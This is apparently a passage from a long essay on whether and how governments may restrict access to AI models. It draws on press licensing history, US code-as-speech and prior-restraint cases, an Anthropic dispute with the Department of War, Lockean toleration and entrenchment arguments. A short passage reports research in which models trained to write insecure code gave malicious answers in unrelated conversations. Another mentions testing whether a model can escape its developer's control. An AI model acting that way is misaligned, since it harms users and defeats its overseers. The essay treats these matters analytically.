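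John Milton attacked the order in *Areopagitica* (1644), which he published without a licence. He argued that people become good by choosing between good and evil, so a licenser who removed every temptation would also remove virtue. He doubted that licensing could work, because bad ideas spread by many routes besides print, and he compared the licensers to a man who tried to keep crows in his park by shutting the gate. He also expected the work to go to the ignorant or the corrupt, because anyone learned enough to judge every book would hate having to read them all.

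Two of these complaints apply quite directly to AI. A filter on hosted models doesn't stop extortionists if they can download open weights, and a company that reviews flagged requests must find people who know enough biology to recognise a dangerous question but are willing to read student homework all day. The complaint about virtue applies less well, because most people wouldn't become better by having a nerve gas recipe and choosing not to use it.

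Milton accepted more control over publishing than his reputation suggests. He would let the law require the printer's name on record and let the authorities burn a harmful book after publication. He would not tolerate Catholicism, and in 1651 he himself served as licenser of a government newspaper. His position was close to a use rule combined with the register Mill proposed for poison sales.

After the monarchy returned, an act of 1662 renewed licensing and limited the number of master printers. It lapsed in 1695 when the House of Commons declined to renew it. The Commons gave mostly practical reasons: the guild's monopoly, imported books stuck at customs, intrusive searches, and a ban on "offensive" books that left the word undefined. Newspapers multiplied, and London had a daily by 1702. The state still punished people for what they printed, and in 1719 it hanged a young printer, John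 Matthews, for a pamphlet supporting the exiled royal family.

The country managed without licensing, although many politicians had thought it couldn't. This is some evidence that governments overestimate the danger of a new technology of expression, and that they can give up control of access while keeping the power to punish. But it is one case, and the government could safely wait because a pamphlet could do little damage until it had persuaded many readers.

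### Where the comparison with the press breaks down

An AI model working as an agent can do more than a printing press, which only prints what someone has written. It can write attack code, run it, read the error message and try again, without any person reading a word. It is hard to see why a theory about speakers and listeners should protect that activity.

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) warns that governments tend to call speech "conduct" when they want to control it. The US Supreme Court has rejected that label for designing a wedding website and for choosing which posts a social network carries. Barthold accepts that a state may forbid using a model to discriminate in hiring, but argues that it may not dictate what goes into the model or comes out.

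This reply works for a chatbot's opinions. It is less convincing for an agent that breaks into a hospital's computer network, because the break-in isn't addressed to anybody. The law could protect text that a person reads but not text that a machine executes, but a user can copy code from a chat window and run it in seconds. If the code does the same damage either way, showing it on a screen first shouldn't make much difference to whether it is protected.

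The other main difference from speech is that a model can supply almost everything a person needs to cause harm except the wish to do it. Suppose an attack takes five steps and an amateur has a 30% chance of managing each one. The whole attack then succeeds 0.24% of the time. A book that makes one step certain raises this to 0.81%, while a model that carries out each step correctly 90% of the time raises it to 59%.

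Defenders of access can reply that the wish to do harm is what matters, since a model's help is not enough until someone decides to use it, and the law can punish that person. American law takes this view of persuasion. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state may punish people for advocating violence only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. But the law treats instructions differently. In 1993 a hired killer murdered three people with the help of a manual called *Hit Man*. Four years later, in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher from the families' lawsuit. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to assist criminals. A developer that tries to stop criminals from using its model is in a much better position, but the case shows that a right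 to publish does not necessarily include a right to help people commit murder.

### Code in the American courts

The First Amendment forbids Congress from making laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts apply it to the rest of American government. Whether it covers software became a practical question in the 1990s, when the United States regulated the export of strong encryption programs as if they were weapons.

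Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. In 1996 a district judge held that source code, the form in which programmers write and read a program, is speech, and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. A panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed in May 1999, by two votes to one. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, but cautioned that much software is surely not expressive.

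That opinion has no force as precedent, though people still cite it as the case that established code as speech. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit decided to rehear the case with a larger group of judges and withdrew the opinion. The government loosened its encryption rules a few months later, and the rehearing never produced a ruling. Mark and Scher also read too much into the opinion when they say the panel denied protection to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. The panel expressly left that question open, because Snuffle did not involve object code.

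*Junger v. Daley* (2000) gives firmer support for protecting code as speech. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for students. Officials had told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing the code without a licence, but would need one for the same code in electronic form. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

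The following year, the Second Circuit showed how much that qualification can matter. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program called DeCSS that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and eight film studios sued. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court agreed that the program was speech, but noted that anyone could run it with a mouse click, without having to understand it. The court upheld an order that barred Corley from posting the program or even linking to it, because the order targeted the program's function rather than its expressive content.

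The principle that code is speech has not stopped governments from restricting code that does something harmful. Mark and Scher list later cases in which courts upheld the indictment of an engineer for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, a requirement that sellers of automated trading advice register, and restrictions on files for making untraceable guns. Whether or not the court called the software speech, the government won each time because of its interest in regulating what the software could do.

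### Permission before publication

American courts are most suspicious of laws that impose prior restraint, meaning they stop speech in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people, which the government had not shown.

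In 1979 a district judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that a nuclear war could end everyone's freedom of speech along with their lives. A newspaper then printed much of the same information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Mark and Scher think a law classifying AI research would face Stewart's test and would probably need hard evidence of danger to pass it.

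Mark and Scher think a licensing system for releasing models would face an easier test because it sets conditions for publication without banning it. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's board of censors, which admitted that it would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the system gave exhibitors too little protection against a mistaken refusal. Mark and Scher conclude from this and later cases that a licensing body needs clear standards and must decide promptly, that a court must be able to review its decision, and that the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal.

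A well-drafted law on model releases could meet all four requirements. The export order of June 2026 would have done about as badly on them as it did on the six tests for an access rule. But the requirements may not apply if a court decides that a licensing rule is unrelated to the content of speech, as with a permit to use a public park.

It is hard to predict which standard courts would apply to a law regulating AI. A law that restricts speech because of its content must normally survive "strict scrutiny", which means the government must have a compelling interest and the law must go no further than necessary to serve it. A content-neutral law must survive the milder "intermediate scrutiny", which requires an important interest and a substantial connection between the law and that interest. Testing whether a model can escape its developer's control looks content-neutral, but testing whether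 it will explain how to make a pathogen may not be, because it involves reading the model's answers and disapproving of some.

Mark and Scher think that a rule against bioweapon instructions could survive even strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to train designated terrorist organisations in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that those organisations were about to attack. If the government can forbid that training without such proof, it can presumably also forbid teaching people to grow anthrax. Mark and Scher are less confident about rules meant to prevent loss of control of AI, a danger some judges may find too abstract.

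Mandatory safety tests also raise an objection that doesn't apply to films, because training a model to behave differently on one subject can change its behavior on others. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models sometimes gave malicious answers in unrelated conversations. Developers who train a model to pass a safety test might therefore change its political answers unintentionally. They could at least compare those answers before and after the training, so this risk is more a reason to check for side effects than a reason to have no tests.

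### Anthropic's case against the Department of War

The best-known speech case about an AI company arose from a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The department wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and Amodei publicly explained why on 26 February 2026. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a law meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

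On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a *Preliminary Injunction Order* that barred the agencies from enforcing these measures while the case continued. Lin found that Anthropic would probably prove retaliation. To do so, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response.

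The government said it had acted because Anthropic refused its terms, not because of anything the company said. Lin replied that if that were true, the department would presumably have just stopped using Claude. Instead, officials had attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology" and tried to cut it off from customers that had nothing to do with the military.

Lin made the ruling final on 27 August. By then, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government had largely abandoned its argument that Anthropic had a secret way into deployed models. It relied instead on a loss of "trust", which it attributed in its own memorandum to the company's hostility in the press.

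On 25 September, two of three judges on the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals reached the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation under a different statute, rejecting Anthropic's retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces their reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and in those years the department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million. The department acted only when negotiations failed, so the judges concluded that Anthropic's refusal to agree had caused the designation. The third judge did not address the speech question but thought that the statute did not authorise the designation.

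The timeline is less conclusive than the majority suggests, because the restrictions on Claude's use were as old as the advocacy. The change came in February when, within three days, the department issued an ultimatum and the company publicly refused it. The majority's explanation is plausible for the department's own purchases, since a buyer can reject a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but it explains much less well why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the court probably would.

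Both courts agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public advocacy about AI, but neither decided whether Claude's outputs are speech. Because the retaliation claim was enough, Lin twice declined to rule on Anthropic's argument that the government had discriminated against the content of its expression. The injunction therefore helps a company that criticises the government, but does not address whether a user has a right to the company's model.

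### Weights, answers and the risk of protecting too much

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write to train and run a model, because people read and discuss them much as cryptographers discussed Snuffle. They doubt that courts will protect the weights, because these are billions of numbers that serve as instructions to a machine. Even specialists barely understand them, so nobody can use them to express an idea to a colleague.

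As it stands, that argument would also deny protection to recorded music. A digital recording of a symphony is a long list of numbers that no listener can read, but a government that banned it would be restricting music. The Supreme Court protected video games as speech in 2011, although players never see the code. A better reason for treating weights differently is that a recording always reproduces what the musicians chose to play, while a model can produce text that nobody chose. Courts may eventually give weights the same protection as their outputs, adjusted for what else the weights can do.

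EFF goes further, arguing that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional problems as restricting encryption did. The comparison fits someone who wants to publish weights or a paper about them. It is weaker for a hosted service such as Fable 5, because Bernstein wanted to publish a method, while Anthropic keeps its method secret and sells the results.

For hosted services, Barthold's argument from the right to receive information is stronger. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont had a right to receive the *Peking Review* even though the Chinese government had no First Amendment rights. Barthold concludes that people likewise have a right to receive a model's output, whether or not the model has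 any rights. Since the government may not make people sign a request for propaganda, it probably also may not make them register to read a model's views on a political subject such as Taiwan.

Barthold adds that pressure on a developer also restricts its users. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book, because a seller liable for every book on the shelves would stock fewer of them. Similarly, a developer facing large penalties for any harmful answer would probably refuse many harmless questions too.

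Barthold also argues that developers are editors. They choose training data, set goals and write guardrails, and when Google's image generator produced Black Nazis in 2024, people blamed Google for its choices. A Florida judge doubted this reasoning in 2025, in a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had talked to a chatbot made by Character.ai. The judge was not ready to accept that "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, partly because no human had chosen them. The case settled before an appeal. Barthold answers that Jackson Pollock did not choose where each drop of paint would land either. But Pollock decided when a painting was finished, while no editor sees most chatbot conversations.

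Mark and Scher instead base the case for protection on the user's speech. Someone who asks a model to draft a letter to a newspaper means to say something, even if the wording is a surprise, so the letter is the user's own speech, written with a more powerful tool. This seems right for letters and essays, but it fits less well when people ask a question because they don't know the answer. The right to receive information is a better basis for protecting that use.

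The editor argument also protects a developer's freedom to refuse users, so it doesn't help a student who is refused. If a filter is an editorial choice, the developer has a constitutional right to it, and a law requiring wider access could violate that right. Supporters of a broader right have therefore turned to legislation, such as Montana's "right to compute" act of 2025.

Rozenshtein worries that courts will protect too much. The free-speech group FIRE, the libertarian Cato Institute and others had told Lin's court that Claude is "fundamentally expressive". *A First Amendment Right Not To Use AI for Evil?* (Brown, 2026) quotes Rozenshtein's response that if the First Amendment covered everything an AI does, large parts of the economy would become impossible to regulate. He accepts that the First Amendment will often protect outputs for the sake of people who want to receive them. But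 the military was using Claude's outputs mainly to do things, and a government must be free to drop a tool whose outputs it dislikes.

Protected speech can still be restricted. Corley's program was speech, and Corley still lost. A court that follows *Corley* and looks at what an output does can rely on this point. Barthold, who thinks that most current proposals restrict speech because of its content and would fail strict scrutiny, can rely on it much less. On that view, as models take over bookkeeping, medical advice and the control of machinery, more ordinary safety law would have to pass a test designed for censorship. Courts might respond by weakening the test, and newspapers would lose protection along with chatbots.

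### Proportionality and freedom of thought in Europe

European courts rely less on whether something counts as speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. In *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990), which concerned a satellite dish, the European Court of Human Rights held that restricting the means of receiving information interferes with the right to receive it. A ban on a widely used model would very probably count as interference too.

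The state can still justify the interference if it shows that the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim such as public safety, and is "necessary in a democratic society", which the Court takes to mean that it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court wanted to block one website that insulted the memory of Atatürk, but the authorities blocked all of Google Sites. A doctoral student lost access to his own unrelated site, and the Court found a violation. By the same reasoning, a government that could filter requests for attack code would struggle to justify switching off the whole model.

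This approach suits general-purpose AI better than arguing over whether weights resemble source code, because a court can protect a political essay more strongly than an exploit without first classifying the whole model. But nobody knows in advance how a court will strike the balance. The Court also leaves national governments some discretion, which they can use to exaggerate a threat.

Freedom of thought gets stronger protection than freedom of expression. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights let states limit how people manifest a belief, but never what they think, even in an emergency. If using a model legally counted as thinking, a state could never stop anyone from using one to get a nerve gas recipe, so courts have good reason not to extend the right that far.

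In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, set out four elements that the right to freedom of thought might include. People should not have to reveal their thoughts, be punished for them, or have others alter them by impermissible means, and states should maintain conditions in which people can think freely. A rule that withholds a model bears at most on the last of these. A government would come much closer to violating the others if it read everyone's conversations with their models, or secretly had a model trained to change its users' political opinions. This right is therefore a better argument against watching and manipulating people who use AI than against limiting what a model will do for them.

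## Whether control of AI should be handled as religion was

Europeans once fought wars over who would control the church. Many countries eventually let people choose their own church, and some gave up having an official one. If control of AI is becoming just as dangerous to fight over, perhaps a democracy should settle it the same way, by letting people choose their own AI.

### The two halves of religious liberty

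The First Amendment forbids Congress from making any law "respecting an establishment of religion, or prohibiting the free exercise thereof". Free exercise means people may practise any religion or none. Non-establishment means the state has no official church. American courts usually treat these as two separate clauses, but Velloze, in *The Single Religion Clause*, argues that they express one principle, that government may neither help nor harm religious institutions.

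Applied to AI, free exercise would let people use whatever model they choose. Non-establishment would stop the state from imposing an official model or an official set of machine values, meaning what a model is trained to favour, avoid or refuse. A country can have one without the other. England has an official church but lets people worship elsewhere, and a government could offer a public model while leaving people free to use others.

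Velloze's principle would be too strict for AI, because a ban on government help would rule out public money for research computing or for free models in libraries. Government offices also have to use some model, and no model is free of values, as Pope Leo XIV points out in an encyclical discussed in The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* A workable version of non-establishment would let a tax office choose its own software but not let the government dictate the values of the models everyone else uses.

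These two things are hard to separate in practice. An executive order of July 2025 required US agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) count procurement rules as part of a much wider federal effort to dictate the values of models that millions of people use. A company that trains one model for all its customers might change it for everyone to keep the government's business.

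Non-establishment restrains only the state. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has complained about companies imposing their values, but this is a separate problem unless the state requires or backs those values.

### Locke's case for toleration

Christians had long held a theory of why rulers should persecute. Goldie, in *Locke on Religious Toleration*, traces it to St Augustine, who read the words "compel them to come in", from one of Jesus's parables, as permission to use force on people who strayed. Locke, in *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), replied that the state exists only to protect "civil interests", such as life, liberty, health and property. He gave three main reasons why it should not try to save souls.

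One argument for religious toleration is that force can't change what people believe. Salvation requires sincere faith, and prison or torture can at most make someone pretend to believe, so persecution fails by the persecutor's own standards. Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, answered in 1690 that force can work indirectly, by making people consider arguments they had ignored. Waldron added in 1988 that a ruler who can't force a heretic to change his mind can still suppress the books that would spread the heresy.

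Locke's argument that force can't change beliefs mostly fails for AI, because a government can keep attack code from an extortionist without changing his mind. It can often do this while the model runs on its developer's machines. The argument works better against an attempt to spread official values, since making everyone use a patriotic model won't necessarily make them patriotic. But a model that talks to people every day might well change their opinions without force. Locke allowed rulers to persuade like anyone else, although he was thinking of arguments that listeners would recognise as the ruler's.

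Locke's next reason is that rulers know no better than their subjects which religion is true. Princes disagree about religion as much as anything else, so if everyone had to follow their own prince, at most one country would be right and salvation would depend on where people were born. Locke compared himself to a man whose disease has only one cure, which nobody has identified. That man would hardly be safe taking whatever the ruler prescribed. Locke said he would go into trade if a prince ordered it, because the prince could make up his losses if the business failed, but no prince could compensate him for losing heaven.

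Locke's argument for religious toleration applies quite well to a model's values. Officials have no special knowledge of whether a model should encourage someone to forgive an unfaithful husband, and if every government set its own machine values, the advice people got would depend on where they were born. The argument applies much less well to dangerous skills. British and American government testers could count how often Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack, and they probably learned things that most users don't know. Such tests can't settle how much risk is worth taking, but Locke left that kind of decision to the state because it concerns lives and property. A government can also compensate a hospital for losing access to a model, for instance by paying for a security firm.

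When a model refuses to discuss abortion drugs, it both lacks a useful capability and takes a moral position. We can use Locke's idea of civil interests to ask whom a government-required refusal protects. A government that forbids nerve gas recipes can point to the people the gas would kill, but it can't point to a similar injury when it forbids an answer for being blasphemous or unpatriotic. Abortion remains a hard case because people disagree about whether there is a victim.

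Locke also argued that nobody could have given the ruler this power, because people can't believe things on someone else's orders, and it would be reckless to leave their salvation to a ruler who cares less about it than they do. Mack, in *Locke on Toleration*, reads many of the letter's arguments as showing that no one would rationally authorise a ruler to use force against them over religion.

People do authorise governments to control dangerous tools, for a reason that doesn't apply to religion. A neighbour's attack code might harm other people, whereas Locke stressed that a neighbour's mistaken worship does not. Suppose that access to a hacking capability is worth $5 a year to the average person, and that other people's access costs each person $20 a year. Everyone would like to keep their own access, but the average person would be $15 a year better off if a rule removed everyone's.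 If other people's access did no harm, as Locke thought of other people's worship, nobody would have this reason to agree to the rule.

The benefit of access to a whole general-purpose model could easily outweigh the harm, so people have more reason to authorise a narrow restriction than a broad one. They have little reason to let the state choose a model's values. For example, requiring everyone to use a government-approved model does not protect a person whose neighbour asks a model whether to leave the priesthood, because the neighbour's question does not endanger them.

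### Madison and the official church

In 1784 Patrick Henry proposed that Virginia tax its citizens to pay Christian ministers. Taxpayers could choose which church got their money, so this was a mild kind of establishment. Madison opposed it anyway in *Memorial and Remonstrance* (1785), and the bill failed.

Madison began from the claim that religion is a duty to God that comes before any duty to society. Most people have no comparable duty to use AI. Someone who can't worship has to violate what they regard as their highest obligation, while someone who couldn't use Fable 5 in June lost a useful tool. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, and a good reason not to give access to AI all the protection that conscience gets.

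Madison's other arguments depend less on God. He warned that a government that can establish Christianity can just as easily establish one Christian sect, and that a government that can make a citizen pay threepence to support a church can go on to demand full conformity. If one party gave officials the power to correct political bias in AI models, its opponents would inherit that power when they won an election, and might define bias very differently. The warning applies less to restrictions on dangerous skills, because a statute can list code for cyberattacks and pathogens, and a court can tell whether officials have kept to the list. A court would struggle to decide which ideology is neutral.

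Madison also feared what a government might do with an official church, since rulers who wanted to destroy liberty could find the clergy "convenient auxiliaries". A favoured AI company might be just as useful to a government if its model answered most voters' questions about politics. Finally, Madison objected to the special exemptions that Henry's bill gave Quakers and Mennonites, because he thought favours violated equality as much as burdens did. The same objection applies to the secret list of "trusted partners" in the August framework.

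### Whether AI can stop being a prize

Locke and Madison argued that toleration brings peace. Locke blamed the religious wars on the refusal to tolerate different opinions, not on the differences themselves. He imagined a state that stopped people with black hair or grey eyes from trading or bringing up their children. He argued that those people would soon become as dangerous to the government as any sect, because oppression would unite them. Madison wrote that governments in the "old world" had spilt torrents of blood trying to suppress religious differences, and that Henry's bill had already set Virginia's sects against each other.

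Suppose two equally strong factions want to control the church. The winner gains 10, the loser loses 30, and both lose a further 5 from the fight itself. Each faction's expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 − 5 = −15. If nobody can control the church, each gets 0, so both are better off, although each would rather win. A faction should prefer to fight only if it thinks it has more than an 87.5% chance of winning.

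A faction may also accept toleration while it is weak and abandon it later. Locke observed that zealots without power "preach up toleration" until they have the court on their side. Perhaps for this reason, states seldom abolished official churches all at once. The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, left German territories with official churches, and England's Toleration Act of 1689 left the Church of England in place. Both settlements reduced the stakes of religious control, but did not eliminate them, by giving at least some religious minorities legal protection.

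The peace argument applies well to the values of AI models. If the winner of an election can decide how every AI model responds to questions about immigration, each party has more to fear from losing. A constitutional rule that no government may decide this would make elections less dangerous for everyone.

AI's capabilities are much harder to remove as a prize than religion was. A church without state support is what Locke called a "free and voluntary society", which can expel its members but can't imprison anyone. Churches got their power to persecute from the state, so the state could take it away. A model that finds software flaws gives its owner power over hospitals and armies whether or not any government supports it. If the US government gave up all control of such models, their developers would still have that power, as would any foreign government with enough chips.

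In the numerical example, a faction that stops fighting while its rival continues loses 30, compared with the 15 it could expect to lose by fighting. Each side therefore needs to know that the other has stopped. This is fairly easy to see with an official church, since everyone knows whether they still have to pay for it. A data centre looks much the same whatever is running inside it, so factions or countries that agreed to give up a dangerous capability would need inspections, as countries do for nuclear weapons.

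Another possibility is to divide control of AI among many owners. Locke hoped that congregations with equal rights would "watch one another" and stop any of them from changing the government, and Madison argued in *The Federalist* that a large number of sects protects religious freedom. Several developers with similar models might also restrain each other, which is a good reason not to let a government license only one. But a developer with a much better hacking tool might be able to shut down its rivals' computers, whereas a large church can't stop a small church's prayers from working. Dividing a capability among millions of people also gives it to extortionists. The case for many owners is therefore strongest when no single owner could use the capability to defeat all the others or kill thousands of people.

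### Calves, peyote and general laws

Locke thought the law should treat an act the same way in church as at home. Killing an infant is a crime in both places, and a man who may kill his own calf at home may also sacrifice it in church. By the same reasoning, breaking into a hospital's network is still a crime when someone uses a model to do it, and searching one's own code for flaws is still lawful. This supports rules on how people use AI, because the choice of tool doesn't change whether an act is lawful.

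But Locke added an exception that resembles an access rule. If disease had destroyed much of the country's cattle, the ruler could forbid everyone to kill calves "for some while" so that the herds could recover. Killing a calf would not directly injure anyone, but Locke allowed the ban because it applied to everybody, was temporary, and had nothing to do with worship. A short suspension of one dangerous capability in every comparable model might meet these conditions. The June order did not, since it covered one developer's models and excluded people by nationality.

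Locke would not tolerate atheists because he thought that promises and oaths could not bind them. This was a claim about public safety, and countries found it was wrong when they later let atheists testify in court and sit in parliament. A government that treats every foreigner as a security risk may be making the same kind of mistake.

American courts have heard cases very like Locke's. In 1993 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida city's ban on animal sacrifice, because the city still allowed people to kill animals for many other reasons. Cases are harder when a law aimed at everyone happens to burden someone's worship. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), a drug rehabilitation organisation had fired two men for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, at a Native American Church ceremony, and Oregon had refused them unemployment benefits. The Court held that the Constitution doesn't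 require religious exemptions from neutral laws that apply to everyone.

*Smith* remains controversial. In 1972 the Court had let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, because the state lacked a strong enough reason to refuse. Congress tried to restore that stricter test in 1993, but its statute now binds only the federal government. Locke would probably have agreed with *Smith*, since he wrote that disagreeing with a law made for the public good doesn't "deserve a dispensation". Velloze also thinks exemptions depart from the original meaning of the First Amendment.

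If access to AI had the protection that *Smith* gives religion, users would have little defence against a law that banned every tool for breaking into networks, but a better case against one that banned AI tools and allowed equally dangerous older ones. Under the stricter test, the government would have to grant an exemption unless refusing it was the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Oregon could have exempted a small number of worshippers without giving up its drug laws, but almost everyone has some use for a general-purpose model, so exemptions could leave very little of the rule. The hospital's security engineer would do better to ask for an exemption based on competence.

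*Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021) matters more for tiered access. In that case, the Court said that a law is not generally applicable if officials can grant exceptions at their discretion. If the same standard covered AI, a government that approved some hospitals and rejected others on vague grounds could not rely on *Smith* and would need a compelling reason for each rejection.

Religious users of AI already have rights. The Religious Freedom Institute's *Emerging Tech and Religious Freedom* warns that lawmakers are largely unaware of how religious organisations use the technology they regulate. A law that required every chatbot to be neutral between religions, for instance, would forbid a church from running one that taught its own doctrine. Ordinary religious liberty law can deal with that case without treating AI itself as a religion.

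### Who counts as the church

Margaret Hu, a law professor at William & Mary, has called for a "separation of AI church and state". VCU Humanities Center's *Public Interest Technology in the Age of AI* (2025), announcing a lecture by Hu, describes AI companies as operating "almost as separate sovereigns" in close alignment with the government. It calls for separating an "AI State" that serves corporate interests from the state that serves the public. William & Mary Law School's *Professor Margaret Hu Joins the Washington Signal Lunch Hour Podcast* summarises a podcast in which Hu was most worried about the privatisation of government power. Private contractors build and run systems that assess risks and flag suspects, and it is hard to challenge a decision when nobody will explain how the system reached it.

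Hu has also discussed the "separation of tech and state" with another law professor, Claudia Haupt. According to Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture*, they see technology firms as something like a religious establishment. *Why We Need a Separation of AI Church and State*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, takes the comparison further, arguing that the medieval Church minted coins, sold salvation and wrote the law on usury, while AI laboratories sell tokens (units of text), promise to save civilisation and write their own safety frameworks. The comparison is loose, because nobody has to pay an AI company as people once had to pay tithes. It fits best where the state lends a company its power, as New York will when it enforces safety frameworks that developers wrote themselves.

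Copying the separation of church and state exactly would defeat Hu's purpose, since separation also protects churches from the state. American courts let churches choose their ministers without following the laws against employment discrimination. An AI company with similar independence might be able to turn away safety auditors. *From Gods to Google* (2025), an article in the Yale Law Journal, argues that the Supreme Court's protection of religious dissidents' speech has already created rights that logically extend to technology firms, and that these rights now obstruct sensible regulation. Hu told a Senate committee that "the law must govern AI", and clearly doesn't want AI companies to have a church's immunity. Hu's proposal only needs to borrow the rule that private institutions should not exercise public power.

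Isaac Barnes May, the legal scholar who wrote the Canopy Forum essay, thinks the church is a set of beliefs about AI. May is concerned about effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and the overlapping community of "rationalists", many of whom expect superintelligent AI to save or destroy humanity. May applies a test from a 1979 case that asks whether a belief system deals with ultimate questions, is comprehensive, and has outward signs such as rituals or clergy. Predictions of extinction or utopia fit the first part, and May compares the effective altruists' pledge to give away 10% of their income to a tithe. May concedes that the requirement of outward signs is the hardest to satisfy.

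May warns of a religious kind of regulatory capture, in which one community supplies the experts for universities, company boards and policy meetings, and the public doesn't know what they have in common. The worry is reasonable because people who all learned from the same books can share the same mistakes. But a government can test whether a model writes working attack code without believing anything about superintelligence. The Supreme Court also held in 1980 that a law doesn't establish a religion merely because it agrees with one. So even if May is right that these beliefs are religious, a restriction can be legitimate when it rests on evidence that people outside the community can check. A restriction that rested only on the community's prophecies would fail Rawls's standard. May would keep the believers in debates about AI policy but wants to make sure that other people take part too.

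## Whether restricting access must entrench those in control

May fears that one community will capture AI policy. This is part of a wider objection that whoever controls access to AI will become very hard to remove. Entrenchment means a lasting fall in the chance that anyone can replace or overrule whoever holds power. A company that grows rich from a restriction isn't entrenched if rivals can still overtake it and lawmakers can still change the rule.

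### Howard's argument

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, stated the objection most fully in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards for the strongest models and perhaps licences to develop them.

The argument starts from generality. Nobody can make a computer that is useful for writing letters but incapable of writing a blackmail threat, and Howard thinks the same is true of a general-purpose model. A regulator who wants a guarantee against misuse must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a narrow service based on it. The rest of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

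1. If the public gets only a restricted service, someone else must keep full access to the model.
2. Full access gives its holders an advantage that grows over time.
3. The holders can use that advantage to stay in control.
4. Therefore, restricting access entrenches them.

Howard writes that licensing and surveillance of models will "likely" be counterproductive and that the effects may be impossible to undo. This is weaker than claiming that restricting access always entrenches those in control. The premises don't establish that stronger claim, because people who can keep control might not try to, and others might stop them. Howard also limits the argument to a future in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. If progress stalled, the rules would at worst be unnecessary and lead to some regulatory capture, which Howard says "we can live with".

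Catalini's more recent essay, *Intelligence wants to be free*, similarly warns that government approval of models could create a "caste system" of people with and without the best AI. But Catalini expects openness to win eventually, after what might be a long, dark period. That fits the weak claim, that restrictions usually entrench those in control, but contradicts the strong claim that they must. If only the weak claim is true, a legislature can try to write a restriction that doesn't entrench them.

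Howard also argues that restrictions won't work, since thieves can copy weights and any large company could train its own model for about $100 million. This seems to undercut the second premise, because a developer's lead won't last if others can steal its model or train their own. Howard replies that the weights would reach governments, big companies and organised crime, but not ordinary people. If so, the public would still be shut out, but the original developer would lose its monopoly. That outcome is bad, but it isn't quite what the argument concludes.

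Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected the cost of the largest training runs to rise to billions of dollars and then tens of billions, which almost no company can afford. That makes it harder to challenge the leading developers whether or not the government restricts access. Those developers already have full access to their own models, and generally no law makes them share it. So a fair test of a restriction, like the test of marginal risk, measures how much harder the restriction makes it to replace them.

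### How a rule can favour the people who control access

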